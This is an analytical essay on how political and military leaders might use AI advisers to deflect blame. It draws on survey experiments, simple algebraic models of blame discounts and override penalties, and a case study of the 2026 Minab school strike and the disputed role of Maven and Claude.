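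Officials may also understand their critics better than survey experiments can show. Participants in the experiments read a short, neutral account and rated it alone. A real judge faces election rivals and local reporters who have a motive to mention the ignored risk score, as the Milwaukee prosecutor discovered. The law might have protected Kentucky's judges from such critics even if it did not change the average citizen's opinion.

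Public opinion may also have changed since Kentucky passed its law in 2011. By the time Ozer and colleagues ran their surveys in 2021 and 2022, disputes over racial bias had damaged the reputation of commercial tools such as the risk-scoring program COMPAS, so following an algorithm may no longer have worked as an excuse the way it did in 2011.

### Two predictions about the operator

A judge can reject an algorithm's recommendation, but the operator of a highly autonomous weapon may have little to decide. Philosophers and social scientists have made very different claims about who is to blame in that case.

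Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines whose behavior their makers and users cannot fully predict. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, it seems unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible for something they could not foresee or control, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that it would be wrong to use these weapons.

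*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to "killer robots", summarises the usual reply, which appeals to command responsibility. Nobody controls what the weapon does after launch, the argument goes, but programmers decided how it would behave and commanders decided to deploy it, so they are accountable if they failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm. Marcus Schulzke adds that armed forces already share responsibility this way, since senior leaders constrain what human soldiers can do.

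Madeleine Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. It is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

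Matthias and Sparrow ask who deserves blame, while Elish describes who gets it. Both accounts can be right, since people may blame an operator who doesn't deserve it. But they lead to opposite predictions about observers. People who reason as Matthias and Sparrow do should blame the operator less as the machine takes over more of the work, whereas people who create crumple zones should go on blaming the operator.

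Experiments on car crashes give Elish some support. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people gave a fully autonomous car an average blame rating of 75.6. When an automated system and a human shared control and both made mistakes, the system's average rating was 48.5. But when only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed an erring machine about as much as an erring human. The human's presence seems to reduce the blame on the machine mainly when the human could also have prevented the crash.

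The most direct military evidence favours the opposite prediction, that delegating to a machine reduces blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much of the work a human or a machine did. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. They also trusted the operator less, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

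This rules out the simplest version of the crumple zone, in which operators take the same blame however little they control, but not a milder version in which blame falls more slowly than control. Suppose an operator's control over a strike falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, and their blame falls from 80 units to 50. Blame has declined, as Zwald and colleagues found, but the operator still takes far more than their control justifies. To test Elish's idea properly, researchers would have to compare how fast blame and control fall.

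Two of the three researchers had also worked on the study of judges, in which following the software did not reduce blame. The results most likely differ because of the degree of delegation. The judge took advice but made the decision, whereas the operator of a fully autonomous drone leaves the decision to the machine. People may excuse someone who had no choice, but expect an official who had one to use their own judgment.

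*Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a counterinsurgency mission. Telling them explicitly that a commander would be responsible for the weapon's mistakes did not increase support for the autonomous drone, as would be expected if a responsibility gap troubled the public. Describing the autonomous drone as even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target increased support a great deal. However, the experiment measured support before any mistake had happened, and people may care more about who is responsible once people have died.

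### How far soldiers defer to AI

Soldiers can use an AI adviser as an excuse only if they follow its advice. Recent experiments suggest that they are often sceptical of such advice, although many legal and ethical scholars assume that they will follow it too readily.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer by eye.

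| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute this to military education and training in AI. They also infer from the last row that both groups were much more likely to distrust the AI than to trust it too much.

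That inference is doubtful. The AI's advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so 44 per cent of all rounds would be nearly 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets who had scored 77 per cent in practice are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. The figure probably includes many rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

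The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), which doesn't suggest that they saw AI as a special kind of adviser. They switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This is how people should behave if they want accurate advice. But nobody was going to blame a cadet for misidentifying a drawing, so the experiment measures automation bias without any motive to avoid blame.

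*Black Box Warfare* (2026) made the stakes more realistic by having 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a real targeting system to consider proposed strikes. Shereshevsky, who carried out the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes its results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the evidence. The researchers found no automation bias.

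These soldiers were most reluctant to rely on AI for strikes that could cause a scandal, although a soldier who wanted AI as an excuse should want it most for those strikes. They may have expected more blame for trusting a machine, or thought they could share the blame more convincingly with a human officer. Their reluctance may also have had nothing to do with blame, if they thought the AI was less accurate and worried more about its mistakes when more lives were at risk.

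Soldiers may also act differently in an experiment than in war. A reader made this objection in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post about the study on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. The reader cited reports that Israeli operators in the Gaza war approved targets from Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, commanders made the decisive choice before any operator looked at a target.

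Some soldiers may barely use an AI's advice. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets film of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if the person showed hostile intent. In some clips, labels like those of an AI system identified what the person was wearing or carrying, not always correctly. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to the cadets' decisions. With so few cadets, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong.

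The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that they trusted their own eyes. A minister deciding whether to bomb a distant compound must rely entirely on other people or systems for information about it, so the experiment probably understates how much leaders depend on AI.

Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine to spare themselves guilt if things go badly, whether or not anyone else would blame them.

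AI can increase the number of strikes even if officers are sceptical about individual targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the analysts' targets and only 30 per cent of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes on the analysts' advice and 5,475 on the AI's.

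### From the operator to the minister

These experiments measure blame on judges and drone operators, or how much soldiers rely on AI, but none measures blame on a minister or a head of government. The results for operators are a poor substitute. When people blame an operator less, the blame may move to the machine, its manufacturer, the commander who deployed it or the minister who authorised its use, or it may disappear. A leader would welcome some of these outcomes and dread others, and Zwald and colleagues' finding about operators doesn't show which to expect. We also can't assume that blaming the algorithm more means blaming the leader less, since Ozer and colleagues found that people can blame an algorithm without blaming the official any less.

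The machine probably doesn't take all of the blame. Lima and colleagues cite research showing that people blame AI systems more than simple machines such as vending machines, but less than humans. Letting a weapon act alone is also unpopular. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey did not measure blame, but a minister who authorises something so unpopular could be blamed when it goes wrong, even if the weapon's autonomy protects the operator.

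In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) expects leaders to face consequences if a war goes badly after they adopt a machine's recommendations. These could range from censure to removal from office or command. His own experiment did not test this prediction. In October 2023, he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when humans kept some control, when its purpose was not lethal and when an international body oversaw its use. Officers who hoped to blame a machine might resist outside oversight, but an overseer's approval would also give them another party to blame.

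## How the motive changes when and how far leaders delegate

A leader who expects a blame discount may follow an AI adviser that is wrong more often than they are, as the example of the walled compound showed. Simple algebra shows how much more often the adviser can be wrong if we imagine a leader who cares only about blame. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### How inaccurate an adviser a leader will accept

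As before, *p* is the leader's own chance of a mistake, *q* the AI's, *B* the blame for a failure after deciding alone and *d* the blame discount. The leader follows the AI when *q*(1 − *d*)*B* is less than *pB*, which means when

*q* < *p*/(1 − *d*).

Blame avoidance can lead to too much delegation or too little. A leader who errs 10 per cent of the time and expects 30 per cent less blame for mistakes made by following the AI will accept one that errs up to 14.3 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, that could mean about 43 extra mistakes. If following the AI adds 10 per cent to the blame (*d* = −0.1), the leader will reject any AI that errs more than 9.1 per cent of the time, including some that err less often than the leader.

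The discount probably depends on how far the leader delegates. In the laboratory, handing the whole choice to another person cut punishment by 69 per cent, while taking an AI's advice cut it by about 20 per cent. Our leader would accept an error rate of up to 32 per cent with the first discount and 12.5 per cent with the second. But if the leader let a weapon act alone, people could see that as abdicating responsibility and blame the leader more than if he or she had made the decision, so the discount would be negative. A leader who expects that would prefer a system that proposes targets for a person to approve.

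Colleagues' use of AI may also affect this motive. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), a study of attitudes to using AI, found that people expected more regret when they went against the prevailing norm, and more after relying on AI than on human advice. The first minister to use AI for a given kind of decision may therefore fear more blame than the tenth. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) adds that worry about their image could push people towards or away from AI, even when neither money nor reputation is at stake.

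The amount of blame, *B*, cancels out of the rule. This distinguishes blame avoidance from laziness, which otherwise looks similar. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a comparable rule for people who follow an AI to save effort. They will accept a loss of accuracy no larger than the value of the effort saved divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If the effort saved is worth 2 units and the reward and penalty total 100, they will give up 2 percentage points of accuracy. If the total rises to 1,000, they will give up only 0.2. Harsher penalties therefore make a lazy official think harder, but they don't make a leader who cares only about blame any choosier, because the blame avoided by delegating grows in proportion to the penalty.

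### Which decisions are worth handing over

Like Fiorina's legislators, a leader who delegates may lose credit as well as blame. If *C* is the credit for a success and *c* the share of it lost by following the AI, following an equally accurate AI pays when

*pdB* > (1 − *p*)*cC*.

With a 10 per cent chance of failure and equal shares (*c* = *d*), a leader will delegate only if the blame for a failure is more than nine times the credit for a success, because there are nine successes for every failure. At a 50 per cent chance of failure, blame only has to exceed credit, while at 1 per cent it must be more than 99 times as large. The motive should therefore matter mostly for decisions that are likely to fail or whose failure would be punished very heavily. Negativity bias lowers these thresholds, so a leader who feels blame twice as keenly as credit will delegate the 10 per cent decision once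 blame exceeds 4.5 times the credit.

Routine air strikes may meet this condition even though most of them succeed, because ministers get little credit for hitting the right target. A raid to capture a famous terrorist is different because, although it may well fail, a leader who wants the credit has a reason to be seen making the decision personally.

Leaders may also keep more of the credit than of the blame. *How Leaders’ Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice* cites earlier research in which people who had followed an algorithm claimed more responsibility for successes and shifted the blame for failures. If the public believed leaders who did this, and leaders lost credit a third as fast as they shed blame, the ratio of nine would fall to three. But that research concerns what people say about themselves, and the public may not believe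 them.

### Overruling advice that is already on record

Suppose the AI has recommended either striking or holding fire, only one of which is right, and let *w* be the chance that the AI is wrong. Following it fails with probability *w* and overriding it with probability 1 − *w*. With an override penalty of *v*, again as a share of *B*, the leader overrides only when (1 − *w*)(1 + *v*) is less than *w*(1 − *d*), which means when

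*w* > (1 + *v*)/(2 + *v* − *d*).

Without blame effects, the leader overrides the AI whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. With a discount of 30 per cent and an override penalty of 50 per cent, the leader overrides only when more than 68 per cent sure that the AI is wrong.

| Blame discount (*d*) | Override penalty (*v*) | Highest AI error rate accepted, if the leader errs 10% of the time | Chance of AI error needed to override |
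|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 14.3% | 68% |
| 30% | 0 | 14.3% | 59% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| −10% | 10% | 9.1% | 50% |

Suppose a commander faces 100 cases in which the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. Following it leads to about 60 mistakes and overriding it to about 40. But following it brings total blame of 60 × 0.7*B* = 42*B*, and overriding it brings 40 × 1.5*B* = 60*B*, so a commander who wants to minimise blame follows the AI despite the extra mistakes. In the last row of the table, following and overriding both add 10 per cent to the blame, so this distortion disappears. That row resembles the results for judges, whom readers blamed slightly more whether or not they agreed with the algorithm.

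Doctors may face a stronger override penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had missed the bleeding too, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. If these percentages are treated as amounts of blame, the discount is about 11 per cent and the override penalty is about a third. A radiologist who cared only about blame would then need to be about 60 per cent sure the AI was wrong before disagreeing with it.

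A visible effort to check can shrink the penalty. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later study by the same team, in which 75 per cent of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and wrongly rejected the warning. The share fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked at the scan twice. A minister who wants to reject a target might likewise ask for a second human assessment first, though there may be no time for one.

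The penalty also depends on whether the AI recommended the standard option. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 Americans to judge a cancer doctor whose patient had come to harm. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45, and those who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI advised a non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, and the difference was not significant. German physicians, who serve as experts in that country's courts, showed a similar pattern. If voters and parliaments judge leaders this way, an AI's advice will make conventional options harder to reject but give leaders little cover for choosing unusual ones.

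### False alarms and missed attacks

Observers rarely treat wrongly taking a risk the same as wrongly playing it safe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an official who chooses between a safe and a risky option after an algorithm recommends one. The official has information that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's answers in court. A mistake is worse for the official if it went against the recommendation, and how much worse can depend on which kind of mistake it was.

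Suppose the risky option is an air strike and the safe one is holding fire. Letting a real target go brings a loss of *h*, and hitting civilians brings a loss of *g*. Wrongly holding fire when the AI advised a strike adds *x* to the loss, and a wrongful strike when it advised holding fire adds *y*. The example below uses *h* = 10, *g* = 90, *x* = 20 and *y* = 100.

| AI's recommendation | Highest chance of hitting civilians at which the commander strikes | Example |
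|---|---|---|
| None | *h*/(*h* + *g*) | 10% |
| Hold fire | *h*/(*h* + *g* + *y*) | 5% |
| Strike | (*h* + *x*)/(*h* + *g* + *x*) | 25% |

The commander's estimates of these chances already account for whatever the AI's advice reveals about the target, so the rise from 10 to 25 per cent comes entirely from the fear of having contradicted that advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect officials to suffer little for being too cautious. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. The same may be true of a commander who rejects an AI's advice to fire, unless the target later kills someone. When an AI warns of an attack, however, leaders would probably be punished more for ignoring the warning than for acting on it. A president who dismissed the warning and then lost a city would never be forgiven, whereas after a pre-emptive strike nobody may be able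 to prove that the warning was false. An AI's warning could therefore push a leader to strike on weak evidence, and the leader could easily ignore the AI when it reported no attack.

Tennis offers evidence that people respond to such differences. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines what umpires did after tournaments began to review calls with Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system. The share of close balls they called "in" rose from 42.8 to 49.0 per cent. They made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out. A plausible reason is that a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so it is more embarrassing when the replay exposes it.

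In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, giving officials more to lose by contradicting the algorithm never makes them follow it less often and never improves their decisions. The damage is greatest in uncertain cases, because an official who is sure of the answer has no mistake to fear. Fear of contradicting the algorithm can even make decisions worse than they would be without its advice. A commander who is right 90 per cent of the time alone, but too frightened to contradict an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, goes from 10 mistakes in 100 decisions to 30.

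Their remedy is to design software that less often gives the recommendation people are afraid to contradict, and sometimes gives none. In one of their examples, the best algorithm for an official without this fear gives no recommendation in the middle third of cases. If officials are afraid to contradict "safe" recommendations, the algorithm should give those in fewer than a third of cases. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) develops a related method that gives a recommendation only where people often go wrong without one. A leader looking for an excuse might oppose either design, because without a recommendation they must answer for the decision alone.

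The model differs from the rule above in having a penalty for overriding but no discount for following. It also doesn't require fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess show that ordinary loss aversion leads to the same choices when losses are measured from the outcome that the recommended option would have produced. A minister who hates the thought of having been wrong when the machine was right would behave this way even if the public never found out.

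### Asking only when the answer will help

A leader can avoid the override penalty by not consulting the AI at all. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models this choice for physicians, assuming they are safe from lawsuits when they prescribe a standard treatment. A physician who prescribes something else after the AI recommends the standard treatment takes on more liability than one who never consulted it. In the model, physicians also earn a fee for using AI, so they use it in easy cases, where it is unlikely to contradict them, but may avoid it in uncertain ones, where its advice would be most useful. Making the AI more accurate can make them avoid it more.

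The same logic applies to a minister who has already decided to strike. Let *f* be the share of the minister's failed strikes that the AI would have endorsed in advance. Consulting it reduces the minister's expected blame when *fd* > (1 − *f*)*v*, which means when

*f* > *v*/(*d* + *v*).

With a discount of 30 per cent and an override penalty of 50 per cent, asking the AI reduces the minister's blame only if it would have endorsed more than 62.5 per cent of the decisions that failed. If it would have endorsed 80 out of 100, asking removes 80 × 0.3 = 24*B* of blame and adds 20 × 0.5 = 10*B*. A better AI that would have endorsed only 40 removes 12*B* and adds 30*B*, so a minister trying to avoid blame would prefer the worse AI.

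That calculation assumes that unwelcome advice becomes public. A minister who can keep it secret should always ask the AI, and then cite it only when it agrees. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found something similar in American criminal courts, where judges selectively invoked risk scores to justify harsh pretrial conditions. Language models make this easier because a user can reword the question and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of producing an endorsement, three attempts would produce at least one 78 per cent of the time. Repeated answers from one model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, and someone might find the attempts in the logs.

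Blame avoidance could also lead leaders to consult AI only about unpopular decisions, where there is little credit to lose. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility, so why do so many leaders* (2016) describes experiments in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for others as when choosing for themselves. In one, people booking for their bosses delegated more when the bosses would know who had booked, which suggests fear of blame. However, ScienceBlog reports that they also delegated more for their bosses than for themselves when the bosses would not know, and that they delegated only to people with the authority to take responsibility, which software lacks.

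Yet people do delegate moral choices to software. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between paying for a mosquito net for one child and paying for vitamin A for seven, or to delegate the choice. In a first study of 800 people, mostly students, 17 per cent delegated when they could hand the choice to an AI and 6.75 per cent when they could hand it to another participant. Making the choice unpleasant made little difference, as 16.2 per cent delegated to the AI when deciding which donation to destroy, compared with 17.7 per cent when deciding which to make. This counts against the idea that people turn to AI especially for unpleasant choices, although destroying a donation is much milder than ordering an unpopular war.

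### Opaque software and a human to approve it

Hüholt and Szech's second study, with 4,843 Germans and Americans, suggests why a leader might prefer software that is hard to assess. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9 per cent when the donation was hypothetical to 29.7 per cent when it was real, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Participants with an AI available also rated AI's moral abilities higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into trusting an AI whose abilities are unclear because doing so relieves them of responsibility.

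The participants' own explanations fit less well. In the first study, 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44 per cent of those who delegated to a person. Many more said the AI would decide better. This could be the self-deception that Hüholt and Szech suspect, or the participants may simply have believed it. Nobody could punish them, so at most the study shows a wish to feel less responsible.

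A leader who fears public blame may want the software's accuracy record published, because it can protect someone who agreed with the software when it was wrong. In the radiology experiment, when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how rarely the AI missed a problem. The most useful system for avoiding blame may be one with a good general reputation whose reasons in any particular case can't be reconstructed, because nobody could then show that the leader should have noticed the mistake.

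Leaders also have a reason to keep a human approver, even one who rarely improves the decision. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) begins with a hypothetical bank whose AI-assisted lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, the supplier says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance staff cannot find one decisive act. This confusion benefits the bank's chief executive because suspicion falls on other people.

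Suppose an AI takes 30 per cent of a leader's blame and an officer who approves each target takes 30 per cent of the rest. The leader keeps 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). A leader who errs 10 per cent of the time when deciding alone would then accept a system that errs up to 20.4 per cent of the time, so a safeguard meant to catch mistakes would make the leader more tolerant of them. The officer also faces an override penalty and may approve targets they doubt, even though they may know they risk becoming a moral crumple zone.

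### Leaders who also care about the outcome

Few leaders care only about blame. Let *W* be the weight that a leader gives to the harm from a failure, in the same units as *B*. Leaving credit aside, the leader now follows the AI when

*q* < *p*(*B* + *W*)/((1 − *d*)*B* + *W*).

If a leader cares as much about the harm as about the blame, errs 10 per cent of the time and expects a 30 per cent discount on blame, they will accept an AI that errs up to 11.8 per cent of the time, rather than the 14.3 per cent they would accept if only blame mattered. If the harm matters nine times as much as the blame, the limit is 10.3 per cent, and blame avoidance hardly affects the decision. Once leaders care about harm, the limit also depends on the amount of blame. If the blame triples while the leader's concern about the harm stays the same, the limit rises from 11.8 to 12.9 per cent. Leaders who expect a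 discount can therefore be expected to rely more on AI when elections or investigations approach and the potential blame grows.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial changed little, so following the advice more often brought little visible benefit. The judges may have been afraid to override the algorithm, or they may just have wanted to look tough on crime.

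Deferring to an algorithm more often can still improve decisions when officials' own judgment is poor. The same three economists report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. McLaughlin and Spiess also acknowledge that reluctance to override may help when the official's priorities differ from the designer's. A minister who cares too little about foreign civilians would kill fewer of them if afraid to override a cautious targeting system. The benefit then depends on who sets the system's level of caution, and in a defence ministry that may be the minister's own staff.

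Officials evidently override algorithms despite fear of the override penalty. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies that found frequent overrides. It also describes a laboratory study in which participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. Either the penalty is small in practice or many people trust their own judgment enough to risk it.

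Nobody knows *d* or *v* for a head of government, or even whether the discount is positive or negative. A prime minister who expects an AI's agreement to reduce blame, as it seemed to for the radiologists, will rely on AI too much. One who expects it to increase blame, as it seemed to for the judges, may reject a system that would have killed fewer people by mistake.

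## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the dispute over whether AI was to blame

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers had just begun calling parents to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the second missile landed less than a minute after the first. It hit the area of the prayer room, where staff had sent children for safety, and few of those children survived.

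Early death tolls were probably too high. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths, which The New York Times (2026) and many others repeated in March. In April the local prosecutor lowered an official toll from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. By October, Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, which may explain the higher early tolls.

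US forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an advisory AI, to prepare strikes very quickly, so anyone who wanted to blame software for the children's deaths could do so.

### The explanations, from March to October

On 7 March, President Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that the strike "was done by Iran." He gave no evidence, and Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said only that the matter was under investigation, according to ProPublica. Two days later, a reporter asked why nobody else in the administration was blaming Iran. Trump replied, "Because I just don't know enough about it," and said he would accept the results of the inquiry.

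Many critics already suspected AI. On 4 March, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used Anthropic's Claude for tasks that included identifying targets. Claude was already in the news because Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it hours before the attack. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military was relying on AI in Iran. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (OECD, 2026), an AI-written entry in an international incident monitor, stated that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the mistake.

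On 11 March the Times reported the preliminary findings of the military's own investigation, which were that the United States was responsible and that officers at Central Command had worked out the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Investigators had considered whether AI was at fault, but unnamed officials told the paper that this was unlikely and that the cause was probably ordinary human error. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that humans had the final say.

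A week later, the news site Semafor went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

In July, CNN's sources blamed senior commanders. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that the commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

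In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, and days later Bloomberg published the most detailed reconstruction so far, based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The officials described outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises this account, but its headline is misleading because the Pentagon had not assigned blame. The Pentagon's spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the incident remained under investigation.

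### How a school stayed on the target list

The history of the building is well established, because anyone can check commercial satellite images. What happened to the information inside the US government is known almost entirely from anonymous officials. Their accounts, put together, suggest this sequence:

1. The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, and by 2018 it had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
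2. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets.
3. The DIA passed the site to Central Command with a code that still labelled it a military target.
4. Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.
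5. Commanders approved strikes despite the warnings about old data.
6. Officers at Central Command produced the coordinates, and US forces fired two Tomahawks.

Several checks should have interrupted this sequence. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally look over each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer who saw a recent photograph but no older one might have had little reason to be suspicious.

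By the time of the strike, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site beforehand.

Who was at fault depends on what went wrong with the data, and reports differ on that. If no one had noticed that the building was now a school, the analysts were careless. If an analyst noticed but had to record it in a separate tool, the fault lies more with whoever let the military run intelligence systems that don't share corrections. If the database showed a warning that its information was out of date, the commanders who went ahead knew they were taking a risk, even if they knew nothing about this particular school. All three could be partly true. The third is the most damaging to leaders, and it would be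 just as damaging if the armed forces had never bought any AI.

The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. US aircraft bombed it and killed three Chinese citizens. According to the Times, George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

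### What Maven did and did not do

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes and that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own. They also say the software cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven recommended the school site. Both accounts can be true, because Maven could have recommended the site while a commander decided whether to strike it.

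Albergotti's sources said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance, and that it was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Most likely, people had misclassified the site years earlier, and Maven took their classification from the database and proposed the site for the first day. If so, people mistook the school for a naval base and the software repeated their mistake, though an officer reading the list could easily have taken Maven's recommendation as fresh confirmation.

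Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials cited by the Times said Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude drew up no target lists. Nobody outside the government and its suppliers has seen logs that would settle this.

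Maven's involvement in the targeting process is, by itself, weak evidence that AI was to blame. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven would therefore almost certainly have been involved in any mistaken strike there.

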